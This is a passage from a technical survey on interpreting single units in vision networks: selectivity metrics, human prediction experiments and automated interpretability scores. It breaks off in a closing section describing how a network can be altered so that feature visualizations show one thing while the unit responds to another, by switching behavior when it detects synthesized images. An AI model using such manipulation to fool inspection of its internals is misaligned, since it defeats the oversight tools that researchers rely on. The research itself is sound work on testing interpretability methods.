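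In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) test possible descriptions of a unit as they search for one. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes pictures of it, and the unit's activations guide the next proposal. They report AUC scores up to 0.15 higher than those of earlier methods on ImageNet and up to 0.05 higher on Places365. On average, 25% of the concepts were new ones missing from predefined vocabularies. This method improves on choosing a label from the top images alone because a proposed concept can fail the test. But the pictures that guided the choice of concept can't also be used to test it independently.

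## Statistics over all images instead of the top few

Most of the methods above judge a unit by its strongest activations, which are a tiny part of its behavior. If every image in a large collection has a category label, a researcher can instead compare the unit's activations on all images in one category with its activations on all the others. This comparison usually gives much weaker support for an interpretation of the unit than the top images do.

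### Why the top images flatter a unit

In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 photographs, 1,000 show a lamp, and a unit's activation has only four possible values. The last two columns show precision and recall when the images in that row and all rows above it pass the threshold.

| Activation | Lamp images | Other images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 57 | 3 | 95% | 6% |
| 75 | 143 | 1,857 | 10% | 20% |
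| 45 | 300 | 14,700 | 3% | 50% |
| 0 | 500 | 82,440 | 1% | 100% |

This unit is completely inactive on half of the lamp images and responds to 16,560 photographs of other things. Almost anyone who saw only its 60 top images would still call it a lamp unit, because 57 of them show lamps. Lowering the threshold includes more lamp images but adds images of other things much faster, because the collection has 99 times as many of them as lamp images.

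The top images make the unit look most like a lamp detector because lamps are most concentrated there. Lamps make up 95% of the images at the highest activation value, 7% at the next and 2% at the one below. A viewer shown 60 random images from all those that activate the unit would find about two lamps and would probably not associate the unit with lamps.

A numerical index has the same weakness if it uses only top images. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, took at most 100 top images per unit, weighted each by its activation, and found the smallest number of classes $M$ that together account for a set share of the total. With $N$ images, the index is

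$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1},$$

which is 1 when a single class is enough. By this index, they found highly selective units for digital clocks and ladybugs. The index measures how uniform the top images are, so it can't count misses. Rafegas and colleagues also plotted activations for the 400 top images in rank order. Some units stayed strongly active across nearly all 400, while others dropped off after the first few, a difference that the index doesn't capture.

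### Six ways to measure selectivity

Gale and colleagues ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded the activations of 233 units in conv5, and of 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7, the two fully connected layers before the output. Leaving out misclassified photographs favors the units, because when a unit fails to respond to an object, the reason can't be that the network failed to recognize it.

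They compared several measures of how selective a unit is for a class $A$. The last column shows each measure applied to the invented lamp unit.

| Measure | What it calculates | Lamp unit |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Whether every image of $A$ activates the unit more than any other image does | No |
| Precision | The largest share of the 60 top images that belong to one class | 0.95 |
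| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | How far the average activation on $A$ exceeds the average on all other images | 0.57 |
| Recall at perfect precision | The share of $A$ that ranks above every image of another class | 0 |
| Recall at 95% precision | The same, but up to 5% of the images above the threshold may come from other classes | 0.06 |
| Maximum informedness | Recall plus specificity minus 1, at the best threshold | 0.33 |

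Localist selectivity is the strictest measure. Neuroscientists call a cell that meets it a "grandmother cell", after the idea of a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Some of the same researchers had found such units, including a unit for the letter "j", in small recurrent networks that memorize lists of words.

The precision measure is modeled on the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues but uses ImageNet's classes instead of the raters' themes, which makes a high score harder to get. A rater could have accepted 60 images of assorted dogs as "dogs", but ImageNet divides dogs into more than 100 breeds, so a unit that responds equally to all of them would get a low score.

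Morcos and colleagues introduced CCMAS in 2018. If $\mu_A$ is the unit's average activation on images of the class and $\mu_{\neg A}$ its average on all the others, then

$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the two averages are equal, and 1 means that the unit is active only on the class.

Informedness uses specificity, the share of images outside the class that stay below the threshold:

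$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The computer tries every class and every threshold and keeps the highest score. The lamp unit scores highest at a threshold just below 45, where recall is 0.50 and specificity is 0.83.

### The monarch butterfly units

The measures gave very different results for the same network. Gale and colleagues found 14 units in fc7 with a precision above 0.9 and 1,487, about two thirds of those they examined in that layer, with a CCMAS above 0.9. But no unit in any of the three layers was localist. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for unit 255 in fc7, which had a precision of 0.97 for monarch butterflies. At least one photograph of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch photographs did. Allowing 5% false alarms gave much the same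 result.

The highest informedness was 0.91, for another unit that responds to monarchs. At that score, the unit's threshold admits at least 91% of the monarchs and at most 9% of the other photographs. But there are about 580 times as many other photographs as monarchs, and Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold are not monarchs, although an informedness of 0.91 implies at most about 98%. This share was at least 96% for every unit they examined, at the unit's own best threshold.

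They call this share the false-alarm rate, but the same term often means the share of other photographs that exceed the threshold, which here is at most 9%. A reader who confuses the two could judge the unit either excellent or useless.

The first section described unit 1199 in fc6, which has 59 monarchs among its 60 top images and a recall of about 5%. Its informedness is 0.82. At the threshold that gives this score, recall is at least 82%, but almost everything above the threshold is a false alarm. Raising the threshold until only 60 images remain removes nearly all the false alarms, but also nearly all the monarchs.

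Gale and colleagues show this trade-off in a jitterplot, which has one dot for each image. The horizontal position is the unit's activation, and the vertical position is arbitrary and keeps the dots from overlapping. For a localist unit, the dots of one class form a separate group on the right. For unit 1199, the monarchs extend from the highest activation of 95 down to zero, with an average of 39, and dots from other classes lie among them over most of the range. Example photographs with activations of 95, 39 and zero all clearly show monarch butterflies, so poor images can't fully explain the misses.

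### What a high CCMAS leaves out

Even a unit with a CCMAS of 0.9, which is close to the maximum of 1, can get most of its total activation from images outside the class. Its average activation is 19 times as high on the class as on other images, but if ImageNet's 1,000 classes were equally large, the other 999 would account for about 98% of the total.

*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same network, also calculated CCMAS for the class with the second-highest average activation. If a high score meant that a unit was selective for one class, this second score should be much lower. But the average scores for the top and second classes were 0.84 and 0.82 in fc6, and 0.85 and 0.83 in fc7. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class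 among its top images was orangutans, at only 14%.

CCMAS can be misleading because it depends only on two averages and does not reflect how the activations are spread around them. In one invented case, a unit that responds to only one image, out of 100 in a class, has a CCMAS of 1. In another, a unit that is strongly active on everything but slightly more active on every member of one class has a CCMAS of only 0.06, although it is perfectly localist.

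The choice of measure also changes how many units count as selective. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) applied four measures of face selectivity to a VGG-16 network trained to recognize both faces and objects. One measure counted any unit that responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to other things, which corresponds to a CCMAS of 0.33. It classified up to 20% of single map positions as face-selective, while the other three, which also account for how much the responses vary, classified at most 3%. When Lado and Dobs combined each channel's positions into one number, one of the stricter measures selected the most, up to 35% of channels. None of the four agreed closely with a ranking based on removing channels from the network.

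### Output units as a comparison

AlexNet's output units provide a baseline for judging whether hidden units are poor detectors, because training pushes each output unit to respond to a particular class. Gale and colleagues measured the output units in 2019. The goldfinch unit was among the most selective, but its recall at perfect precision was only 8.4%, about the same as that of the best hidden unit. The average over the output layer was about 5%.

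These scores are low because the network classifies an image by comparing its output units with one another. A photograph of another bird can excite the goldfinch unit more than many goldfinches do and still be classified correctly, as long as it excites the unit for its own class even more. The softmax function makes this comparison and turns the outputs into probabilities. After softmax, the goldfinch unit's recall at perfect precision rose to 95.2%.

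Recall at perfect precision is therefore too strict to separate hidden units from units trained to recognize a class. A single unusual or mislabeled photograph can also lower it drastically. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses an important fact, that nearly all goldfinches activate the goldfinch unit more than most other images do. Their average was still much lower for hidden layers (less than 0.25%) than for the output layer, so the measure does show a difference between typical units.

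### What people saw in synthesized images

Gale and colleagues also tested whether feature visualizations reveal what a unit is selective for. For each unit, a program that uses a generator network as its image prior synthesized 100 different images that strongly activate it. The researchers arranged these in a 10 by 10 panel and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Those who answered yes also had to name it. Common colors, shapes or textures didn't count. Five or six of the 333 participants judged each panel.

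| | conv5 | fc6 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 256 | 2,048 | 995 |
| Answers that were "yes" | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Among these units, how often people agreed on the object | 89.5% | 80.4% | 96.5% |
| How often their answer matched the class of the most active photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| How often their answer matched the class with the highest CCMAS | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

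In the hidden layers, few panels seemed to show a common object. When people agreed that one did, the object usually had little to do with the unit's statistics. Participants unanimously saw an object in the panel for one conv5 unit and called it "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, which fits, but the unit's CCMAS was highest for computer monitors. In the 2019 paper by Gale and colleagues, recall at perfect precision was well below 1% for most of the hidden units with interpretable panels.

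The conv5 percentages in the last rows are very uncertain because 4.3% of 256 is only 11 units. The comparison with photographs is also crude because it relies on a single top image or on CCMAS, whose faults are described above. For a unit that responds to dogs in general, the class with the highest average may well be a poor guide to the rest of the unit's behavior.

Each unit in the output layer has a known class, but participants agreed that there was a common object for only 59% of them. Everyone rejected the panel for "toy store", perhaps because a toy store contains so many different things. The test could likewise miss a hidden unit with a clear function, because people may not see one object in its panel. If the unit detected fur or stripes, the correct answer under the rules would be "no".

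### Buses in newer networks

Gale and colleagues examined VGG-16 and GoogLeNet to find out whether AlexNet was unusual. They used units that Zhou and colleagues had already identified as detectors in the journal version of Network Dissection, rather than running the method themselves. In each of three networks, they chose the unit with the highest IoU for "bus". They treated ImageNet's three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus) as one category.

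| Network and training images | Precision | CCMAS | Average activation on buses | Average on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.52 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 157.6 | 15.2 |

None of the three reached the 75% precision that Zhou and colleagues used in 2014. On average, each was several times as active on buses as on other images, but the jitterplots show heavy overlap between the two groups. The worst case was the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, where none of the top images belonged to a bus class.

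These precision figures look better given how rare buses are. Three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are buses, so if the classes were equally large, about 0.3% of the photographs would belong to one of them. A precision of 0.53 would then be about 180 times the precision of choosing images at random. The unit carries information about buses even though nearly half of its top images belong to other classes.

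The labels may also make the units look slightly worse than they are. An ImageNet photograph has one label, usually for its main object. If a street scene labeled "traffic light" also contains a bus, a bus detector's correct response counts as a false alarm. Broden avoids this problem by labeling several objects in the same photograph. Background buses are unlikely to explain all 60 of GoogLeNet's top images, but looking at the images would settle the question.

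### Counting part detectors

*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) tests whether units detect parts of objects, such as wheels or muzzles. Class labels for whole images aren't enough for this test, so the paper uses PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the parts of objects. It tests for 105 parts of 16 kinds of object in an AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet photographs and then to find objects within an image.

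The researchers treated every local peak in a channel's activation map as a detection, however weak, and ranked the detections by activation. Because a conv5 unit's receptive field is much larger than most parts, they trained a formula for each channel and part to move and resize the detected region. A detection counted as correct if its IoU with the labeled part was at least 0.4. They summarized the ranking with average precision.

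The researchers deliberately made the test easy. They showed the network only the object, with hardly any background, and tested it on photographs it had seen in training. They also searched for the combination of channels that best detected each part. For conv5, the best single channel had an average precision of 6.1% without resizing the regions and 19.0% with resizing. The best combinations raised this to 24.2%.

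Even with this help, only 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision of 30%. These were mostly large parts, such as torsos, or ones especially useful for recognizing the object, such as wheels. The best single channel reached 58% for a person's head and 57% for a bicycle wheel, but 4% for a cat's eye and 2% for a person's foot. The results were much better when Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues looked only at recall. Combinations of channels found more than half of the instances of 71 parts. Many combinations therefore respond to most examples of a part but also to much else.

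The same study found matching channels for more parts when it considered only the top images. For each channel and each kind of object, an annotator looked at the 10 photographs of that object with the highest activations and decided whether the highlighted regions covered the same thing in at least seven of them. By this standard, 59 of the 105 parts had a matching channel. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the higher count to the small number of images and to the annotators not checking how precisely the regions covered the part. They suggest that earlier researchers had overestimated the number of part detectors for the same reasons.

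Most channels failed even this easier test. On average across kinds of object, 7% of channels matched a part, 3% matched something in the background, and 10% matched something else, such as a color or texture. About 78% matched nothing that the annotators could identify. One channel responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows, and paws in photographs of cats, so a researcher's interpretation of it would depend on which photographs they chose.

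The training task mattered too. Average precision for parts in conv5 was 18.1% in an AlexNet trained on scenes and 23.2% in one trained on ImageNet. Network Dissection had found more detectors in scene networks, but mostly for whole objects. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that a network learns parts to the extent that its task requires them.

### Does "detector" mean the same thing to both sides?

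Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this type "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers", whereas Network Dissection reports dozens in a single layer. Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "detector". Gale and colleagues partly concede this when they call the level of selectivity required of a detector "a terminological point".

They offer more than one definition, the strictest of which requires a localist unit. A more moderate one requires a threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms, so precision and recall are both above 50%. By the formula in the first section, such a unit must have an IoU above one third, about eight times Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04. None of the pixel scores mentioned so far is that high, not even the 0.293 of the best "train" unit in a ResNet. The two scales aren't fully comparable, because Network Dissection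 fixes each unit's threshold in advance, which limits the IoU. At Network Dissection's cutoff, a unit can count as a detector while missing more than nine tenths of a common concept's pixels, so the label doesn't mean that the unit finds most examples.

The two sides' measurements conflict little. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues call an object detector has a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. Gale and colleagues don't consider the best monarch unit a detector, even though its informedness is 0.91, or a balanced accuracy of about 95%. The comparison somewhat favors the monarch unit, because it is the best of 5,210 units over 1,000 classes and the test left out misclassified photographs.

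The two sides' results seem further apart than they are because of how each side presents them. Bau and colleagues also published a jitterplot, but with 1,000 airplane photographs and 1,000 others, and the two groups look well separated. On the whole of ImageNet, where airplanes are rare, the same unit's false alarms would far outnumber its hits, as in the earlier calculation. Equal samples can show whether airplanes activate the unit more than other things do. To judge how likely a strongly activating image is to contain an airplane, the sample has to contain airplanes about as often as the images the network receives.

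Some of the disagreement is about facts. The claim that unit 1199 is a monarch detector is false if it means that monarchs reliably activate the unit strongly, but true for this collection if it means that the unit's strongest activations nearly always indicate a monarch. The "bus" label for the unit in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet is doubtful under either meaning, because the ImageNet photographs that activate that unit most belong to other classes.

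A unit can also fail every test with object classes and still be an excellent detector of something else. Gale and colleagues think that unit 1199 responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. If this feature were a pattern of orange and black patches, for example, the unit could detect it perfectly while missing monarchs with folded wings and responding to other things with the same pattern. Their statistics would not reveal this, because ImageNet has no label for the pattern. Network Dissection could in principle find such a unit only if Broden had a suitable label.

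The general conclusion about hidden layers also goes further than the evidence. It rests on thousands of units in AlexNet, but on only a small selection of published units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Even for AlexNet, none of the measures is recall at 50% precision, which the moderate definition requires. For unit 255 in fc7, a threshold that admits 60 images misses most monarchs, and the threshold with the highest informedness admits mostly images of other things. The unit might have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold between these two, and anyone with the recorded activations could check.

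## Experiments in which people predict a unit's response

Gale and colleagues suspected that unit 1199 detects some pattern common in monarchs, but they had no label with which to test this. A prediction experiment needs no labels. If pictures show a viewer what a unit detects, the viewer should be able to predict which of two new images will activate it more. The viewer doesn't have to name the pattern, so the experiment can test for patterns that no concept list contains. Researchers can also check each prediction against the unit's recorded activations, whereas the raters who approved Network Dissection's labels only gave an opinion.

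### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first experiment of this kind on units inside a network. On one side of the screen, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a channel of GoogLeNet, and on the other side, nine with the lowest activations. The participant also saw two ImageNet photographs, one with a high activation and one with a low activation, and had to pick the one with the high activation. Guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were photographs in one condition and feature visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method in another. A third condition had no reference images.

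Ten people who knew convolutional networks took part in the first round, which covered 45 channels. Borowski and colleagues chose 36 of these at random and the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with feature visualizations and close to 50% with no reference images. With photographs they were also more confident and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner on average. The result surprised the researchers, who had included photographs only as a simple baseline.

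These accuracies include lucky guesses. If a participant knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$. An accuracy of 92% then means the participant knew the answer in 84% of trials, and 82% means they knew it in 64%. By this estimate, people guessed more than twice as often with feature visualizations as with photographs.

The second round had 23 participants, 13 of them non-experts, and used 80 channels. Experts did not do significantly better than non-experts. With 18 reference images, participants were right 91% of the time with photographs but only 72% with feature visualizations. The first round's figure for feature visualizations was 82%, so that number should not be treated as stable. Participants who saw only one strongly activating image, which is all that many publications show, were right 73% of the time with a photograph and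 64% with a feature visualization.

The results differed widely between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel, only four of the ten participants in the first round were right with feature visualizations, but nine were right with photographs. For another, it was the other way round. The hand-picked channels were at most slightly easier than the random ones. This is some evidence against the suspicion that publications show only the few units people can make sense of, though it rests on nine channels.

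### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualization value it mainly because it is supposed to isolate what activates a unit, such as feathers without the rest of the bird. If it does, people who see the synthesized images should be better at predicting how the unit's response changes when part of a photograph is removed.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested how well people could predict the responses of channels in GoogLeNet. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered part of each with a plain square, 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it left the activation highest in one copy and lowest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the channel more. The researchers recruited 323 workers on Mechanical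 Turk and analyzed the answers of 50 in each of five conditions.

| Reference images | Accuracy, two photographs (first round, 2020) | Accuracy, two covered copies (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Feature visualizations | 82% | 67% |
| Five photographs and four feature visualizations | Not tested | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | Not tested | 66–67% |
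| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Feature visualizations therefore helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did. Each figure is uncertain by three to five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage.

Even the gain over having no references is modest. People without references can assume that the channel responds to the main object and choose the copy that leaves that object visible. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that this rule would be right 63% of the time, as would choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area. Neither rule uses any information about the channel, yet people who saw nine pictures of what excites it were only about four points more accurate than either rule.

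Carelessness is unlikely to explain the workers' scores, because the paper's two first authors, who had designed the task, took every version of it themselves and scored only one to six points higher. Some trials were hard because the two copies produced nearly the same activation, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. Accuracy also varied by channel, from below 50% for one to very high for another that seems to respond to yellow and black.

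### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger and more accurate networks have units that are easier to understand than those in GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014. They repeated the choice between two photographs with nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million photographs and others from 400 million. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people per unit. Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed their quality checks.

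With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80%, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Neither larger networks nor more training images helped, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did worse than GoogLeNet. Feature visualizations were less helpful than photographs in every network where the researchers tried them. (They left out the vision transformers, for which they found no sound way of making such images.)

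Participants also rated their confidence. Confident answers were more often correct in almost all the networks when participants saw photographs, but in two networks at most when they saw feature visualizations. Feeling that they understood a synthesized image was therefore a poor sign of whether they did, which is the danger that Leavitt and Morcos described.

All these results come from the easiest version of the task, in which one photograph is among the most activating in the collection and the other among the least. For a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with captions, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same references but drew the two photographs from less extreme parts of the range. When the more activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, the mildest change, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with feature visualizations. The researchers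 tested the 95th and 85th percentiles only with photographs as references, and accuracy fell further.

In a collection of 1.3 million photographs, only about 13,000 activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile does. Yet people who had just seen the unit's strongest images had trouble recognizing a photograph at that level.

The invented lamp unit of the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose that a viewer has correctly worked out that its top images show lamps, picks whichever photograph contains a lamp, and guesses if both or neither do. Let $p_{+}$ be the chance that the more activating photograph shows a lamp and $p_{-}$ the chance that the less activating one does. Then

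$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{+} - p_{-}).$$

Lamps appear in 95% of the unit's 60 top images ($p_{+} = 0.95$) and in 0.6% of the images that leave it inactive ($p_{-} = 0.006$). Accuracy is 97%, although the top images include only 6% of the collection's lamps. At the 99th percentile, where the unit's activation is 75, only 7% of the images show lamps, and accuracy drops to 53%. For a rare concept, the easy task therefore measures little more than precision among the top-ranked images.

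One objection to the harder task is that it is unfair if a unit responds to one kind of thing at its highest activations and another at lower ones, because viewers can't learn about the second kind from the references. Zimmermann and colleagues answer that the units' activations form a single smooth peak with no separate group at the top, so they expect similar behavior throughout. This answer is weak because a unit can respond to different things at different strengths without producing separate peaks, as with the snow and dogs of Oikarinen and Weng's unit. But if the objection is right, it is also a reason not to interpret a unit from its top images.

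### The case for synthesized images

An obvious objection to these results is that the comparison favors photographs, because participants choose between two photographs, which look more like photographic references whatever the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues respond that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. They add that supporters of synthesized images claim these show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to because they don't have to look natural. That precision should have helped participants with photographs too. The objection still has some force for the narrower goal of finding out how a unit would respond to images unlike any in the collection, which none of these experiments measured.

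The occlusion experiment is also a coarse test of whether synthesized images isolate what causes a unit to respond. A square of 90 pixels can hide a bird's feathers and beak together, so someone who thinks the unit detects feathers would give the same answer as someone who thinks it detects birds. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using squares of a fixed size limits how precisely they can cover the relevant part of an image. A more precise test would compare an image of a bird without visible feathers with an image of a feather on its own.

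Another possible defense is that the researchers used poor settings for the search, since earlier work had tuned these mostly for GoogLeNet. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best settings vary by network and occasionally even between two units of the same layer, so they wrote a procedure that chooses them for each unit. Poor settings could account for some of the weak results in other networks. They explain the first two experiments less convincingly, because those used GoogLeNet itself. However, Borowski and colleagues used the same settings for every layer and suspect that this made some of the images worse.

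A deeper problem may be how strongly feature visualizations activate units. Borowski and colleagues found that the visualizations usually produced activations about ten times as large as those of the top photographs. When they stopped the search at the activation level of real photographs, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything. The recognizable images therefore show what drives a unit far beyond its normal range, where it may respond to different things.

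The mixed condition of the occlusion experiment tested synthesized images alongside photographs, which is how Olah and colleagues use them, and the combination showed no benefit. The results do support a limited defense of feature visualizations, which raised accuracy well above chance in the easy task. They therefore contain real information about units, at least in networks that nobody has altered to make the visualizations misleading.

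Newer methods may produce better images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares three of them on 100 sparse autoencoder features. Four people and two AI models saw sets of four synthesized images without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. Both the people and the AI models rated the paper's own method, EnergyDPS, highest. But the raters did not predict any activations, and they could agree that four images show feathers even if the feature responds to something else. The images still need to be tested in a prediction task like Borowski and colleagues'.

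### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Workers in the 2023 experiment chose which set of reference images fitted a photograph better. Participants in these forced-choice tasks never said what they thought a unit detects. Their accuracy measures how well the images help people predict a unit's response, not whether "lamp" or any other description of the unit is correct.

Suppose the photographs that most strongly activate a unit show lamps in warm yellow rooms, and those that activate it least show the sea. A participant must then choose between another such room and a lake. Participants will choose correctly whether they think the unit detects lamps, yellow or indoor scenes. Photographs from opposite ends of the unit's activation range tend to differ in many ways at once, so several explanations are likely to predict the same choice. To separate these three, a researcher would need pairs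 such as a lamp in a blue room and a yellow wall without a lamp.

Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment reported afterward that they had matched images by color, edges, repeated patterns, orientation and small objects. Some worked by elimination. If one photograph clearly resembled the least activating references, they chose the other without having to know what activates the unit. When the researchers looked through the trials, they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

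Some units do detect colors, so matching by color is sometimes correct. But when the color merely accompanies what the unit detects, people who answer correctly by matching colors only seem to understand the unit. Matching by color is harder in the occlusion task, because both copies come from the same photograph, and accuracy on that task was much lower.

A second person can test a written interpretation of a unit by using only the words to predict its activations, without seeing the pictures. In a version of this test for language models, one model writes a sentence about a feature and another uses the sentence to predict the feature's activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object that a low score may mean that the sentence describes the feature badly, not that the feature is uninterpretable. They count a feature as interpretable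 if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, without a written explanation. This is similar to Borowski and colleagues' approach, but applied to text.

The objection is sound if the aim is to find out which features people can understand. But an experiment to check whether a unit really detects lamps has to include the sentence, because the sentence is the claim being tested.

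### A program in place of the viewer

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. A later paper, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), replaced the human participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. DreamSim compares the images' representations in several vision networks, which its developers adjusted to match human judgments.

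The task stays the same. Let $E^{+}$ and $E^{-}$ be the sets of most and least activating reference images, and $q^{+}$ and $q^{-}$ the two photographs to choose from. Write $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between photograph $q$ and the nine images in $E$. The program calculates how much closer each photograph is to $E^{+}$ than to $E^{-}$:

$$\Delta_{+} = s(q^{+},E^{+}) - s(q^{+},E^{-}), \qquad \Delta_{-} = s(q^{-},E^{+}) - s(q^{-},E^{-}).$$

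It then turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_{+} - \Delta_{-})\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. For example, if $q^{+}$ has a similarity of 0.6 to $E^{+}$ and 0.3 to $E^{-}$, while $q^{-}$ has 0.4 and 0.5, the difference is $0.3 - (-0.1) = 0.4$, and the program favors the correct photograph. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of this preference. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ to 5% of the units on which people had already been tested. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

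In the 2023 experiment, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that no score could do better than about 0.82 across single units, because the human accuracy for each unit is based on only about 30 answers. With two older similarity programs, the correlation for single units was clearly lower.

They also tested the score on units for which no human answers existed yet. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 and 0.59, and ran the task with 236 new participants. Human accuracy was close to the predicted scores, and the correlation was about as high as before. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the predictions came before the answers.

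Without human viewers, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet had the highest average, although Network Dissection had ranked it fourth of five designs. The two rankings are compatible because Network Dissection counted the different concepts a layer covers, while this score is an average over units. The best units scored about equally well in most networks, and most of the variation between networks came from the worst units. Some networks had a separate group of units with scores near chance.

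More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The 2023 experiment had found no such relationship with photographs as references, but it covered only nine networks. A ResNet-50's average score also declined as its accuracy improved during training, after peaking at about 0.93 following the first of 100 passes through the training photographs. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognize. They show examples that fit this explanation but have not tested it directly.

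The network scored above chance even before training. Its units depended heavily on color, so each unit's strongest images looked alike and a viewer could match them. People probably could predict these units' responses to extreme photographs, so the score is accurate in that sense. But because untrained units can score above 0.5, that baseline is too low for judging whether a unit has learned anything, and a unit with no role in recognizing objects can score high. DreamSim's agreement with people doesn't solve this problem, because both may be matching by color.

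An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference between a network's original units and the features of two types of sparse autoencoder. Pach and colleagues had found a very large difference, but they used a similarity score that favors sparse units. The forced-choice score is also biased. Many images leave a sparse feature inactive, and its nine "least activating" references are an arbitrary selection from them. These references have nothing in common, so participants can't use them to rule out an answer. Neither result therefore shows which kind of unit is easier to understand.

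Other researchers have automated related judgments. *AutoPsych* uses DreamSim or an older similarity program to find the odd one out among images, for both neurons and sparse autoencoder features. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* includes a "clarity" score for how easily a viewer can see the theme of a unit's example images, and compares its scores with people's impressions in user studies.

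Zimmermann and colleagues hope that a version of their score could serve as a training goal, but warn that networks might then score well while remaining hard to understand. Their untrained network suggests one way this could happen. Training could raise the score by giving each unit a distinctive color to respond to. People would also pass the forced-choice task on such units, so the task would not expose the problem.

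## Networks built to mislead visualization, and what theory rules out

In the prediction experiments, synthesized images helped people somewhat, but nobody had altered the networks to make those images misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did so in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on the relevant test images. In one of their networks, a unit still responds to photographs of feathers, but its visualization shows a donut.

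### One unit with two behaviors

The search for a feature visualization starts from noise and ends with an image that still doesn't look like a photograph. At every step, a small classifier can tell the image apart from a natural one. A network can therefore contain a switch that makes a unit respond one way to photographs and another way to images from the search.

Take a donut unit $D$, a feather unit $F$ and a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image. Three further units combine them:

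$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C.$$

The constant $k$ must be at least as large as the highest activation of $D$ or $F$. With $k = 100$ and some invented activations, the circuit works like this:

| Input | $D$ | $F$ | $E$ | $B$ | $C$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
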